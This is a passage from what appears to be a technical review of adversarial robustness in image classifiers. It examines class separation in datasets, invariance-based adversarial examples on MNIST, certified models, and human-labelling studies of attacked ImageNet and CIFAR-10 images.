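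This distance still fails for a picture shifted by one pixel, and we would need to measure ε*(x) again under it. Researchers have also trained networks to imitate human judgements of similarity. Mangal and colleagues doubt that any such measure can support a proof, but an approximate distance can still be useful for testing.

### How far apart are the classes in real datasets?

Some researchers defend the usual radii by pointing out that images of different classes are far apart in standard datasets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in ℓ∞. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (part of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes). The table gives the smallest distances they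 found.

| Dataset | Attack radius | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair | Half the smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

All four attack radii are less than half the smallest distance, so balls around differently labelled images do not overlap. The more common MNIST radius of 0.3 is also small enough, but 0.4 is not, because the closest training pair is 0.737 apart.

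Yang and colleagues excluded a few images before reporting these minimums. In SVHN, one picture appeared twice, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5, and they removed three of the 73,257 training examples. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed three duplicated pictures labeled both cat and dog, along with two very noisy images. These exclusions are reasonable, but they show how much a minimum depends on correct labels. They also shrank the Restricted ImageNet pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, so the result does not directly cover full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger pictures.

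Yang and colleagues use the separation to prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class containing the nearest image is robust to any change smaller than r. The changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction stays the same. Mangal and colleagues use this result to argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

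Neural networks can represent robust classifiers, at least for the images they are trained on. When Yang and colleagues included the test images in training, one network reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 43.51% for ordinary adversarial training without those images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that separation between classes is not enough to learn a robust classifier from examples. It constructs a family of tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy on these tasks, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% across the family.

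The separation may show only that the images are far apart, whatever their classes. Yang and colleagues also gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distances fell. In CIFAR-10, they went from 0.212 to 0.125 between training images and from 0.220 to 0.098 between test and training images. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that real classes are better separated than arbitrary ones. But the distances still exceeded the 0.062 needed for the CIFAR-10 radius, and the random labels also met the requirement for MNIST at a radius of 0.1. By the same proof, a perfectly robust classifier exists for the random labels too.

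The averages also indicate that ℓ∞ distance is only weakly related to class in CIFAR-10, as we would expect of a misaligned distance. The mean distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. With ten random labels, an image's nearest neighbour usually has a different label, so 0.476 is close to the average distance to the nearest image of any kind. On average, then, the nearest image of a different class is hardly farther away than the nearest image overall. The difference was larger for MNIST, where the mean distance was 0.990 with the true labels and 0.902 with random ones.

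### Images nobody collected

Measurements on a dataset can only give an upper bound on the class-boundary distance:

ε*(x) ≤ the distance from x to the nearest collected image of another class.

ε*(x) is the distance from x to the nearest possible image of another class, and for photographs the collected image is usually much farther away. Two photographs rarely differ only in their subject. A photograph of a pineapple and one of a goldfinch also differ in background, lighting and framing. If their pixel values differ by 0.3 in root mean square over the whole picture, the two photographs are 116.4 apart in ℓ₂. An editor who replaces only a 40-pixel square, with the same root-mean-square difference inside it, reaches the other class at a distance of 20.8.

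The early measurement by Fawzi and colleagues has the same limitation. They scaled handwritten 4s and 5s to an ℓ₂ norm of 1 and found an average distance of 0.72 from a digit to the nearest example of the other class. Some digits may be much closer to the boundary than 0.72.

Even a complete dataset can give too large a distance. The toy task with vertical and horizontal lines has only ten images of 5 by 5 pixels. A vertical-line image and a horizontal-line image differ mainly in eight pixels, so they are about √8 ≈ 2.8 apart. If the vertical-line image is blended into the horizontal-line image, the horizontal line becomes the brighter of the two just past the halfway point, at a distance of about 1.4. If people go by the brighter line, ε*(x) is at most about half the distance to the nearest image in the dataset.

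Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements apply only to the images they had, and that closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. But collecting more images of the same kind might not help. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. They suggest that even an infinitely large dataset prepared this way might not contain the altered digits that an attacker can draw.

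A dataset provides no useful lower bound on ε*(x) either. Finding an image of another class can lower the known upper bound, but failing to find one does not prove that the ball contains only one class. To learn whether a ball contains images of another class, researchers have to make images within it and ask people what they see, as Tramèr and colleagues did for MNIST.

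## What goes wrong when a model is robust across a class boundary?

If a norm ball contains images of two classes, a model that gives one prediction throughout the ball must mislabel some of them. In the extreme case, a digit classifier that labels every image "3" has no sensitivity examples at any radius, but every 3 that someone redraws as another digit becomes an invariance example. Jacobsen and colleagues use this classifier to argue that the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness leaves out invariance. A developer has to control invariance together with accuracy and sensitivity.

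### A classifier that thresholds its input

The constant classifier is easy to detect because its accuracy is poor. Jacobsen and colleagues describe another classifier that is accurate but still ignores too much. It first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black, then passes the result to an ordinary neural network. MNIST digits are already almost purely black and white, so this step reduces accuracy only slightly. It also makes the classifier very robust, because on a purely black-and-white digit, no change smaller than 0.5 per pixel affects the network's input.

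Jacobsen and colleagues show that a picture of a 1 and a picture of a 4 can become identical after thresholding. An attacker can take a white 1 on a black background, lower the brightness of its stroke from 1 to 0.51, and add the missing strokes of a 4 at 0.49. No pixel changes by more than 0.49, and people see a grey 4 whose strokes look equally bright. The threshold turns the old stroke white again and the new ones black, so the network receives the original 1.

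A smaller radius makes the disguise less convincing. At a radius of 0.4, the old stroke can fall only to 0.6 and new strokes can rise only to 0.4. At 0.3, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. People may or may not still see the original digit, but a threshold of 0.5 recovers it exactly in both cases. A model can therefore be robust at these radii by relying on information that survives every allowed change.

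### Making the changed digits

Tramèr and colleagues put the question to human labellers, building on an earlier experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues. They wanted small changes that turn one digit into another. They made the changed digits without using any model, because human labels are expensive and the same images could then be used to test many models.

For an ℓ₀ limit, which restricts the number of changed pixels, their program worked as follows on a test image of an 8:

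1. It took the training images of all other digits, leaving out the 20% that looked least typical.
2. It rotated these images by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slanted them by up to 20% and resized them by up to 50%. Such changes should not alter which digit people see.
3. It picked the transformed image closest to the 8, in this case a 3.
4. It marked the pixels where the two images differed by more than 0.5 and grouped them into regions.
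5. It applied every possible combination of these regions to the 8. Three regions gave eight candidates.
6. A generative network, trained to produce digits of a given class, scored how plausible each candidate was.

The last steps matter because many differences between an 8 and the nearest 3 are irrelevant. Removing the left side of the 8 is enough to make it a 3, without also lengthening the bottom. Discarding the unneeded regions halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful images differed from their originals by an average of 25.9 pixels, about 3% of the picture.

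The ℓ∞ version is simpler. The researchers chose suitable target digits, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and the program found the closest aligned example t. It then moved every pixel of the original x towards t as far as the radius allowed:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + clip(tᵢ − xᵢ, −ε, ε),

where clip cuts off any difference beyond ε in either direction. The program made 100 changed digits for each limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

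### What the labellers saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original. All labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| Limit on the change | How the images were made | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ (about 25 pixels) | Program | 55% |
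| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The reported counts don't quite fit the 70% rule. For the ℓ₀ images, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 with agreement on a new digit, 34 with agreement on the original and 18 with no agreement, which adds up to 107. Jacobsen and colleagues report 48, 34 and 18, but give the same success rate of 55%. For their ℓ∞ images at 0.3, they count 14 successes but give a rate of 21%. The higher rates probably include images on which a new digit received the most votes but fell short of 70%, since both teams used the most-votes criterion to choose images for testing the models. Under the 70% rule, the rates from Jacobsen and colleagues would be 48% and 14%.

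Even the lower figures show that balls of radius 0.3, the usual choice for MNIST, contain other digits for a noticeable share of test images. At radius 0.4, most balls appear to contain another digit. A person with an image editor found one for about 44 of 50 test images, while the program found one for only 37 of 100. The program's failure to find another digit is therefore weak evidence that a ball contains only one class.

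About 44 of those 50 balls contain another digit, so a model that agreed with people on every image would have a robust accuracy of at most about 12% on the 50 test digits.

### How the models labelled the changed digits

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the successful images to six models and counted how often each predicted the new human label. The undefended model was a ResNet-18, a standard image network. ℓ₀ Sparse defends against changes to a few pixels. ABS compares an image with what a separate generative model of each digit can produce, and Binary-ABS also thresholds the image. The two PGD models were adversarially trained with projected gradient descent. For comparison, the last column gives the usual robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct.

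| Model | ℓ₀ images | ℓ∞ images, 0.3 | ℓ∞ images, 0.4 | Usual robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% | 0% |
| ℓ₀ Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* | 8% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% | 77% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% | 8% |
| ℓ∞ PGD (radius 0.3) | 56%* | 0% | 16%* | 92% |
| ℓ₂ PGD (radius 2) | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* | 1% |

An asterisk marks images outside the set of changes that the model's developers meant it to resist. The ℓ∞ PGD model, for example, was not claimed to resist changes of 0.4. Entries with an asterisk show how the model behaves, but only entries without one count as breaking its defence. The two models with the highest usual robust accuracy at 0.3 mislabelled every successful image made within that radius. At 0.4, Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% by the original labels but agreed with people on only 8% of the successful images.

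The undefended model did best on all three sets. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.3 in effect trains a network to classify a 3 with the faint extra strokes of an 8 as a 3, because each attacked image keeps its original label. The undefended network was not trained to ignore those strokes. Instability alone would not explain its advantage, because an answer counts only if it matches the new human label, and a network that switched at random to one of the nine other digits would match about 11% of the time.

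Most models did better at 0.4 than at 0.3 because the larger change gives the new digit more contrast, which makes a model more likely to respond to it. If two images both convince people, the one with the smaller change is the stronger attack.

The comparison rests on few images, since only 21 at 0.3 had a new human label and 33% of those is 7. The result also depends on the choice of undefended network. In the earlier experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ₀ images, slightly less than ABS (58%) and the ℓ∞ PGD model (56%). It agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images. On that evidence, some defended models were no worse than an undefended one.

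In a better controlled test, Tramèr and colleagues used one architecture and varied only the training radius. They trained one series of networks at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4 and another in ℓ₁ as a stand-in for ℓ₀. As the radius grew, robust accuracy as usually measured rose, but the networks' labels for the changed digits matched people's labels less often.

The harm from adversarial training extended to larger perturbations than the protection did. A network trained at radius 0.2 had a robust accuracy, in the usual sense, of only 6% at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4, so its resistance to meaningless changes hardly extended beyond its training radius. Yet it did worse than an undefended network on invariance examples of size 0.3 and 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues report some harm even for training radii below 0.1.

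In that last result, the networks evidently learned to ignore more than their training required. Within 0.1, a new stroke on a black-and-white digit can reach a brightness of only 0.1 while the old stroke stays at 0.9 or more, so people will rarely see another digit. A model could be constant within that small a ball and still respond correctly to a clear new stroke outside it, so geometry alone does not explain the result. Choosing a radius below the class-boundary distance removes the contradiction from the training task, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will respond properly to larger changes.

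### The certified model

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP, the layer-by-layer certification method that Ghiasi and colleagues later attacked with smooth shadows. The network's developers had proved that, for 87% of MNIST test images, it predicts the original test label everywhere within ℓ∞ distance 0.4 of the image.

On all 100 of the program's images at radius 0.4, including those that failed to change the human label, the network matched the original label 96% of the time. It matched the label people gave the changed image only 63% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 60%, which later work repeats.) On the 50 handmade digits, it matched the human label 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

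These numbers are close to what a model would score by always repeating the original label. People gave 37 of the program's 100 images a new label, so such a model would be right about the remaining 63. On the handmade digits, it would be right about the 12% that people still gave the original label.

The proof is correct, and the network's predictions were as constant as the proof guarantees. But the lower bound on accuracy under attack also assumes that the human label stays constant, and here it does not. Without that assumption, "87% certified accuracy" measures how often the network repeats the label of a nearby test image. A model that agreed with people could have a robust accuracy of at most about 12% on the hand-edited digits, so a certified score of 87% at this radius is a sign that the network ignores changes that matter.

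### Why test accuracy stays high

The certified network classifies at least 87% of the test set correctly, even though a model that ignores the difference between a 3 and an 8 should do badly on ordinary 3s and 8s. Tramèr and colleagues explain this in two steps.

First, the network can fit its training data because differently labelled digits in MNIST are far apart.

Second, the network has to do well on new test images. For that, the dataset must contain some feature that predicts the label, survives large changes and differs from the one people use. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature and construct a small task to show how it arises. A hidden value z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 2 features:

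- x₁ = z/2. People label the input by the sign of x₁, so this is the oracle's feature.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are noisy numbers with mean z/√d and variance k.

The constant k sets how loosely the other features follow the class. In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ agrees with z only 50.5% of the time and is almost useless. But people who assemble a dataset discard odd examples and standardise the rest. Lowering k to 1 + α, for a small α, models this process. With α = 0.1, x₂ agrees with z about 95.5% of the time.

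The classifier that outputs the sign of x₂ has an accuracy of 95.5% on the dataset, apart from a few labelling errors added to the data. Since x₂ is always +1 or −1, no change smaller than 1 can flip its sign, so the robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.99 is also 95.5%. But x₁ is only ±0.5, and changing it by slightly more than 0.5 flips the human label. An attacker with a radius of 0.99 can therefore make this classifier disagree with people on every input.

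The classifier that outputs the sign of x₁ gives the same label as people on every input. Under the usual definition, its robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99 is 0%, because an attacker can always flip the sign of x₁. A leaderboard that used this radius would rank the classifier based on x₂ first.

The task also produces ordinary sensitivity examples. Because of the labelling errors, the most accurate classifier on the dataset uses all the features and gives each of the d noisy ones a weight of about 1/√d. If an attacker shifts each of them by c/√d, the weighted sum moves by about

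d · (1/√d) · (c/√d) = c,

which is enough to change the prediction for a moderate c. With 10,000 noisy features, each has to move by only c/100. So training for accuracy alone leaves the model too sensitive, while training for robustness at a radius above 0.5 pushes it towards x₂.

MNIST appears to contain features like x₂. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that one is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this number is a fairly good predictor of whether a digit is an 8, and ℓ∞ changes of 0.4 barely affect it. It is presumably a poor predictor among handwritten digits in general, because it depends on the pen and the size of the writing. The certified network also does well on held-out test images, which is further evidence that such features exist, whatever they are.

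### Rotated and shifted training digits

If overly robust features come from a dataset that is too tidy, making the dataset less tidy should help. In the artificial task, a developer who knows that x₂ and the noisy features are irrelevant can randomise them during training, which leaves x₁ as the only useful feature. For images, developers usually use data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images with the same labels as the originals.

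Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST. For each training digit, they drew ten random combinations of a small rotation and a shift, attacked each result with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, and trained on the most damaging one. Moving the digits brings images of different classes closer together, as it did when the researchers made their invariance examples. This makes it harder for a network to give the same prediction throughout a large ball around an image.

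With augmentation, standard robust accuracy fell as the radius grew, while networks trained without it and attacked at their training radius still scored 92% at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4. The augmented networks agreed with people more often than the others on the invariance examples at 0.4. Those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network, so augmentation reduced the excessive invariance but did not remove it.

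The experiment also suggests checking whether a model's robust accuracy at a given radius collapses once the test digits may also rotate and shift slightly. If it does, the original score may have depended on the tidiness of the dataset. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because a network may also fail on rotated digits for unrelated reasons.

### Training on both kinds of error

All this evidence comes from MNIST, with at most 100 source images per attack and one group of labellers. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to be robust in large norm balls. They expected the same problem in other tasks once such models existed.

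Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) later repeated the main result on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They trained a small convolutional network with and without ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3, then tested both versions on 100 handmade invariance examples published by Tramèr and colleagues. They also tried to fix the problem by training on 500 invariance examples made by the earlier program. Ten people labelled each of these images, and the most common answer became the training label.

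| Training | Unmodified digits | Sensitivity examples | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then on invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| On both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the invariance examples by 22 percentage points, in line with the earlier finding. Because the test images are the same, this result confirms the effect for another training run but not for new digits or labellers.

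Training on the two kinds of example in turn worked badly, because the second stage undid much of the first. Training on both at once kept most of the gain on sensitivity examples and recovered part of the loss on invariance examples. It was not the best at either. Rauter and colleagues therefore ask which model is best when a fraction ψ of attacks are invariance examples, and score each model by

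ψ · (accuracy on invariance examples) + (1 − ψ) · (accuracy on sensitivity examples).

Joint training scores highest when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.898. For an equal mixture it scores 75.0%, slightly more than the 73.4% for plain adversarial training and far more than the 40.0% for ordinary training. This average assumes that the attacker doesn't pick whichever attack works better. An earlier point in the same run gave a better result, 87% and 76%, but accuracy fluctuated strongly during training, and choosing that point after seeing the test scores makes the model look better than it is.

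The human labels were crucial. When Rauter and colleagues used the attack program's labels instead, further training reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on unmodified digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. This drop is less surprising given how often the program had failed to change what people saw. Relying on human labels makes the method labor-intensive, since someone has to look at every invariance example before a network can learn from it.

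*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tried to avoid that problem on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, twice the usual one. It divides the images within that radius into those that keep the human label and those that change it. An ideal model would keep its prediction on the first group and follow the human label on the second, and could give any answer on images that people cannot name. Plain adversarial training treats all images within the radius alike, and doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy on unmodified images from 81.12% to 64.93%.

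Their method alternates between two kinds of attacked image. To make images that probably keep their label, the attacker raises the model's loss while keeping the changed image close to the original under LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. To make images that may have changed class, the attacker ignores LPIPS and uses the full radius. For these, the training target is a blend,

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ̂),

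where f gives the model's class probabilities and δ̂ is an attack of the same or a larger size. The second term lets the prediction drift towards whatever class the model assigns to the more heavily changed image.

On a large network, this method reached 85.32% accuracy on unmodified images, almost the same as the 85.36% of the best earlier method without extra training data. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it reached 58.04%, compared with 56.17% for the earlier method. Against two attacks at 16/255 that tend to preserve the human label, accuracy rose from 30.87% to 35.31%.

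It is unknown whether the method also reduces invariance errors. Training uses the model's own predictions in place of human labels, and Addepalli and colleagues did not measure how often the finished model recognises the new class of an image whose class has changed. When they removed both special treatments, a smaller network's accuracy against the strongest attack at 16/255 rose from 22.73% to 24.93%, while its accuracy on unmodified images fell from 80.24% to 77.16%. The full method's lower accuracy under attack could mean that the model correctly follows some changes of class or that it is less robust, and only human labels could show which.

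### Large changes to photographs

Researchers have also looked for excessive invariance in ImageNet models without limiting the change to a norm ball. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a photograph of a goose and moves it step by step towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step, the method removes the part of the movement along the gradient, which would change the model's confidence, and adds a small correction to keep the confidence high. The final image looks like the terrier to people, but the model still predicts "goose".

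This worked on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on one with adversarial training at 4/255, but the result is weaker evidence of excessive invariance than it appears. For the ordinary network, the final images differed from the target photographs by only 0.008 in root mean square, or about 3.1 in ℓ₂. An image that is an invariance example when we start from the goose is therefore also an ordinary sensitivity example when we start from the terrier. Tramèr and colleagues had limited invariance examples to a norm ball partly because, without a limit, an attacker can pick any terrier that the model misclassifies as a goose.

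For the network with adversarial training, the final images were about 11.3 from the targets in ℓ₂, and some showed traces of the original animal. Measured by this distance, adversarial training helped. It also helped DeiT-S, a transformer, raising the distance from about 4.3 to 17.8.

A second measurement gives the opposite result for one of the two architectures. Balasubramanian and colleagues blended the original photograph with two of the final images in varying proportions and averaged the model's confidence in the original class. With adversarial training, the average for ResNet-50 rose from 0.56 to 0.83, even though its confidence in the original photographs fell. The average for DeiT-S fell from 0.68 to 0.59. These blends lie far outside the training ball, so the ResNet-50 result resembles the MNIST finding that invariance extends beyond the training radius. But a blend of a goose,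 a terrier and a meerkat may have no clear human label, in which case high confidence in "goose" is not necessarily an error.

Experiments with people offer some evidence in favour of robust models. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for images that differ strongly from a photograph but leave a network's response unchanged. People and several networks then classified these images, which were made from photographs in 12 ImageNet categories. The performance of every ℓ₂-robust network correlated strongly with that of people, while only some ordinary networks showed a significant correlation. This does not contradict the MNIST results, because the correlation measures whether networks and people find the same images hard, and the images were not designed to show a new class.

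*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large image changes that leave a model's correct prediction unchanged, and says it is an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to these large ones. It also notes that researchers have not yet studied such images with the established methods for comparing human and model perception.

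## Do the radii used for photographs reach other classes?

For a few percent of CIFAR-10 photographs, the usual ℓ∞ ball appears to contain an image that people put in another class. For ImageNet, the clearest evidence of such images comes from a ball with ten times the usual ℓ₂ radius. In both cases, researchers altered images and asked people to label them.

The experiments use different norms and image sizes, so we compare their radii by the root-mean-square change in pixel values when an attacker uses the whole radius. This change is the radius itself for ℓ∞ and the radius divided by √d for ℓ₂, where d is the number of pixel values in the image.

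| Dataset | Norm and radius | Multiple of the usual radius | Largest root-mean-square change, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ℓ₂, 3.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 1 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 1 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 2 | 16 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 4 | 16 |
| ImageNet | ℓ₂, 30 | 10 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 3.2 | 25.5 |
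| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 6 | 12 | 27.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 32/255 | 4 | 32 |

Of the four usual radii, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows by far the largest change, so we should expect it to reach other classes first. The size of the change is only a rough guide, because what people see also depends on the pattern of the change and the size of the picture.

### Ten times the usual radius on ImageNet

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the common belief that small changes to a photograph never alter what people see in it. They used the nine broad classes of Restricted ImageNet (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) because few people know all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then a grey screen for another 200, before clicking one of nine buttons.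 Some trials showed only a plain circle or triangle. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often each participant answered at random, and corrected the results for this.

They made the changed pictures by running projected gradient descent against a network they called the guide. They compared four ResNet-50 guides, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ₂ radii of 1, 3 and 10. They concentrated on changes of up to 30 because people can still recognise photographs with random noise of that size.

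At a radius of 30, changes guided by the network trained at 3.0 moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original class. Changes guided by the ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short viewing time does not explain the errors.

The 90% figure alone doesn't show whether people saw another class or just a ruined picture. Participants had no button for "no class", and someone who recognised nothing and clicked at random would miss the original class eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time.

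Another experiment distinguishes between these possibilities. The attacker chose one of the eight other classes in advance and changed the photograph to make the guide predict it. With the guide trained at 3.0 and a radius of 30, participants picked the chosen class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, so they must have seen something of that class in many of the pictures.

Gaziv and colleagues also tried a cruder method with the same radius, blending each photograph towards a random photograph of the chosen class. Participants picked that class no more often than they did for unmodified photographs. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in ℓ₂, so a blend of size 30 moves one less than a quarter of the way to the other. The guided changes were no larger, but the attacker used the whole radius to change features that distinguish the classes.

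Adversarial training probably explains why some guides worked and the ordinary one did not. It makes a network less sensitive to faint patterns, so the attacker has to alter larger features, such as a snout or a wing, which people also rely on. It still typically took about twice as large a change to alter people's answers as to alter those of a second network trained in the same way.

The 60% is an average over photographs and chosen classes, not the share of photographs with a class-boundary distance of 30 or less. That share could be higher, because a photograph needs to reach only one of the eight other classes. It could also be lower, because participants answered by pressing one of nine buttons, and a vague resemblance could be enough to decide which one they pressed. When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure noise, participants picked the chosen class 70% of the time, even though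 the pictures for some classes were often unconvincing. For photographs gathered from the internet and social media, the rate was 55%.

These results do not show that a ball of the usual radius reaches another class. A radius of 3.0 is about 2% of the typical distance between two photographs, while 30 is about 23%. The usual ℓ∞ ball extends only 6.09 in ℓ₂, which is also far short of 30. The edited goldfinch and hermit crab, at distances of 19 and 22, are well outside both balls.

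However, the nine broad classes may hide closer boundaries between the narrower classes within them. ImageNet treats "tabby" and "tiger cat" as separate classes, along with many breeds of dog. Turning one breed into another presumably takes a smaller change than turning a dog into a crab, but the experiment could not have detected a change of breed because both breeds share a button.

### Attacked CIFAR-10 images at the usual radius

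In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the model at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, with 73.71% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a standard robustness test, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. The researchers then asked people about images from this test to find out how many of the 2,629 attacked images still showed their original class.

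Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images, choosing from the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They had no time limit. They then labelled the unattacked versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was a fourth labeller for the attacked images.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. They called an invalid image deceptive if most of the people and the model gave it the same wrong class. In some of these pictures, the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that were absent from the originals. Deceptive images made up 39% of the invalid ones, so

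0.39 · 727 ≈ 284,

or about 2.8% of the 10,000 test images. For roughly that share of the test set, AutoAttack found an image within 8/255 that people assign to another class. The other invalid images were ambiguous, meaning that the labellers could not make out the original class but did not settle on the model's answer either.

With a deceptive image, both the human label and the model's prediction change, so the image is neither a sensitivity example nor an invariance example. The model predicts the new class that people see, whereas on MNIST the most robust models kept predicting the old digit after people had started to see a new one. Robust accuracy counts the model's prediction as an error because the label still comes from the original photograph.

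The estimate of 2.8% could be too high, because some of the photographs were hard to classify before they were attacked. The model gets 6.32% of unattacked test images wrong, so about 632 of the 2,629 were misclassified without an attack. Some of these may be blurry or mislabelled, and people might disagree with the official label even on the original image. Bartoldson and colleagues did not subtract such cases from their count of invalid images.

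The figure may also be too low. AutoAttack is designed to fool the model, and it changes what people see only as a side effect. On MNIST at radius 0.4, a person trying to change the digit succeeded far more often than a program did, and nobody made a comparable effort here. The labellers also never saw attacked versions of the 7,371 images on which the model withstood AutoAttack. If the ball around one of those images contains a picture of another class, the model probably gives that picture the original label, which would make it an invariance example. A study of successful attacks cannot find such examples. All the attacked images also came from attacks on a single model, and attacks on another model would produce different images.

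Three labellers from one team is also a small group for this kind of judgement. A majority of two out of three is 67%, just short of the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required from a much larger group. Bartoldson and colleagues published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could check their estimates.

CIFAR-10's low resolution limits how far the result applies. At 32 by 32 pixels, an animal's head may be ten pixels across, and people must guess at ears and muzzles from slight differences in shading. A change of eight brightness steps can alter these differences. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixels and shows the same head in far more detail. The usual ℓ∞ radius for ImageNet is also half as large. Bartoldson and colleagues say that other benchmarks need their own measurements.

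The problem may also affect training. An attack of the kind used in adversarial training took only ten steps to turn a test image of a horse into one that people could read as either a horse or a dog. If the picture had come up in training, the network would have learned to call it a horse. This example shows how adversarial training at 8/255 could teach a network wrong labels, though one picture doesn't establish how common the problem is.

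### Is there a ceiling on robust accuracy?

If some attacked images no longer show their original class, a model that agrees with people will be marked wrong on them. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the highest score people could get by assuming they would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the model had classified correctly. Of the other 2,629, the three people labeled about 1,675 correctly on average. The total is 9,046 of 10,000, or 90.46%.

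The assumption overstates people's accuracy, because they would probably make a few mistakes among the 7,371. But the attack does not account for all of the missing 9.5 percentage points. On average, the three people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unattacked versions. If this means 25 percentage points, they would have mislabelled about 11% of the unattacked versions. The attack then accounts for about 6.6 of the missing points, and the other three or so come from images that people would have mislabelled without it.

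The 90.46% figure is not a strict limit for models either, because when people cannot name an image, a model can keep predicting the original class without contradicting them. A model has to choose between agreeing with people and passing the test only on the deceptive images. If these make up 2.8% of the test set, a model that agrees with people on every nameable image can score at most about 97.2%. To score 100%, a model would have to keep predicting "horse" for a picture that people call a dog. This holds whichever model the attacker used to make the picture, because the picture lies in the ball either way.

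Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the invalid images from the benchmark. Their model's robust accuracy then rises from 73.71% to

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) ≈ 79.49%.

The estimate for people, calculated as before, rises to 96.46%. The model's new score is slightly inflated because the model had misclassified every removed image. Attacks on a different model would turn a different set of photographs into invalid images, and someone would have to label those before comparing the two models.

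A separate line of evidence in the same paper also points to a limit near 90%. The researchers trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images each, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

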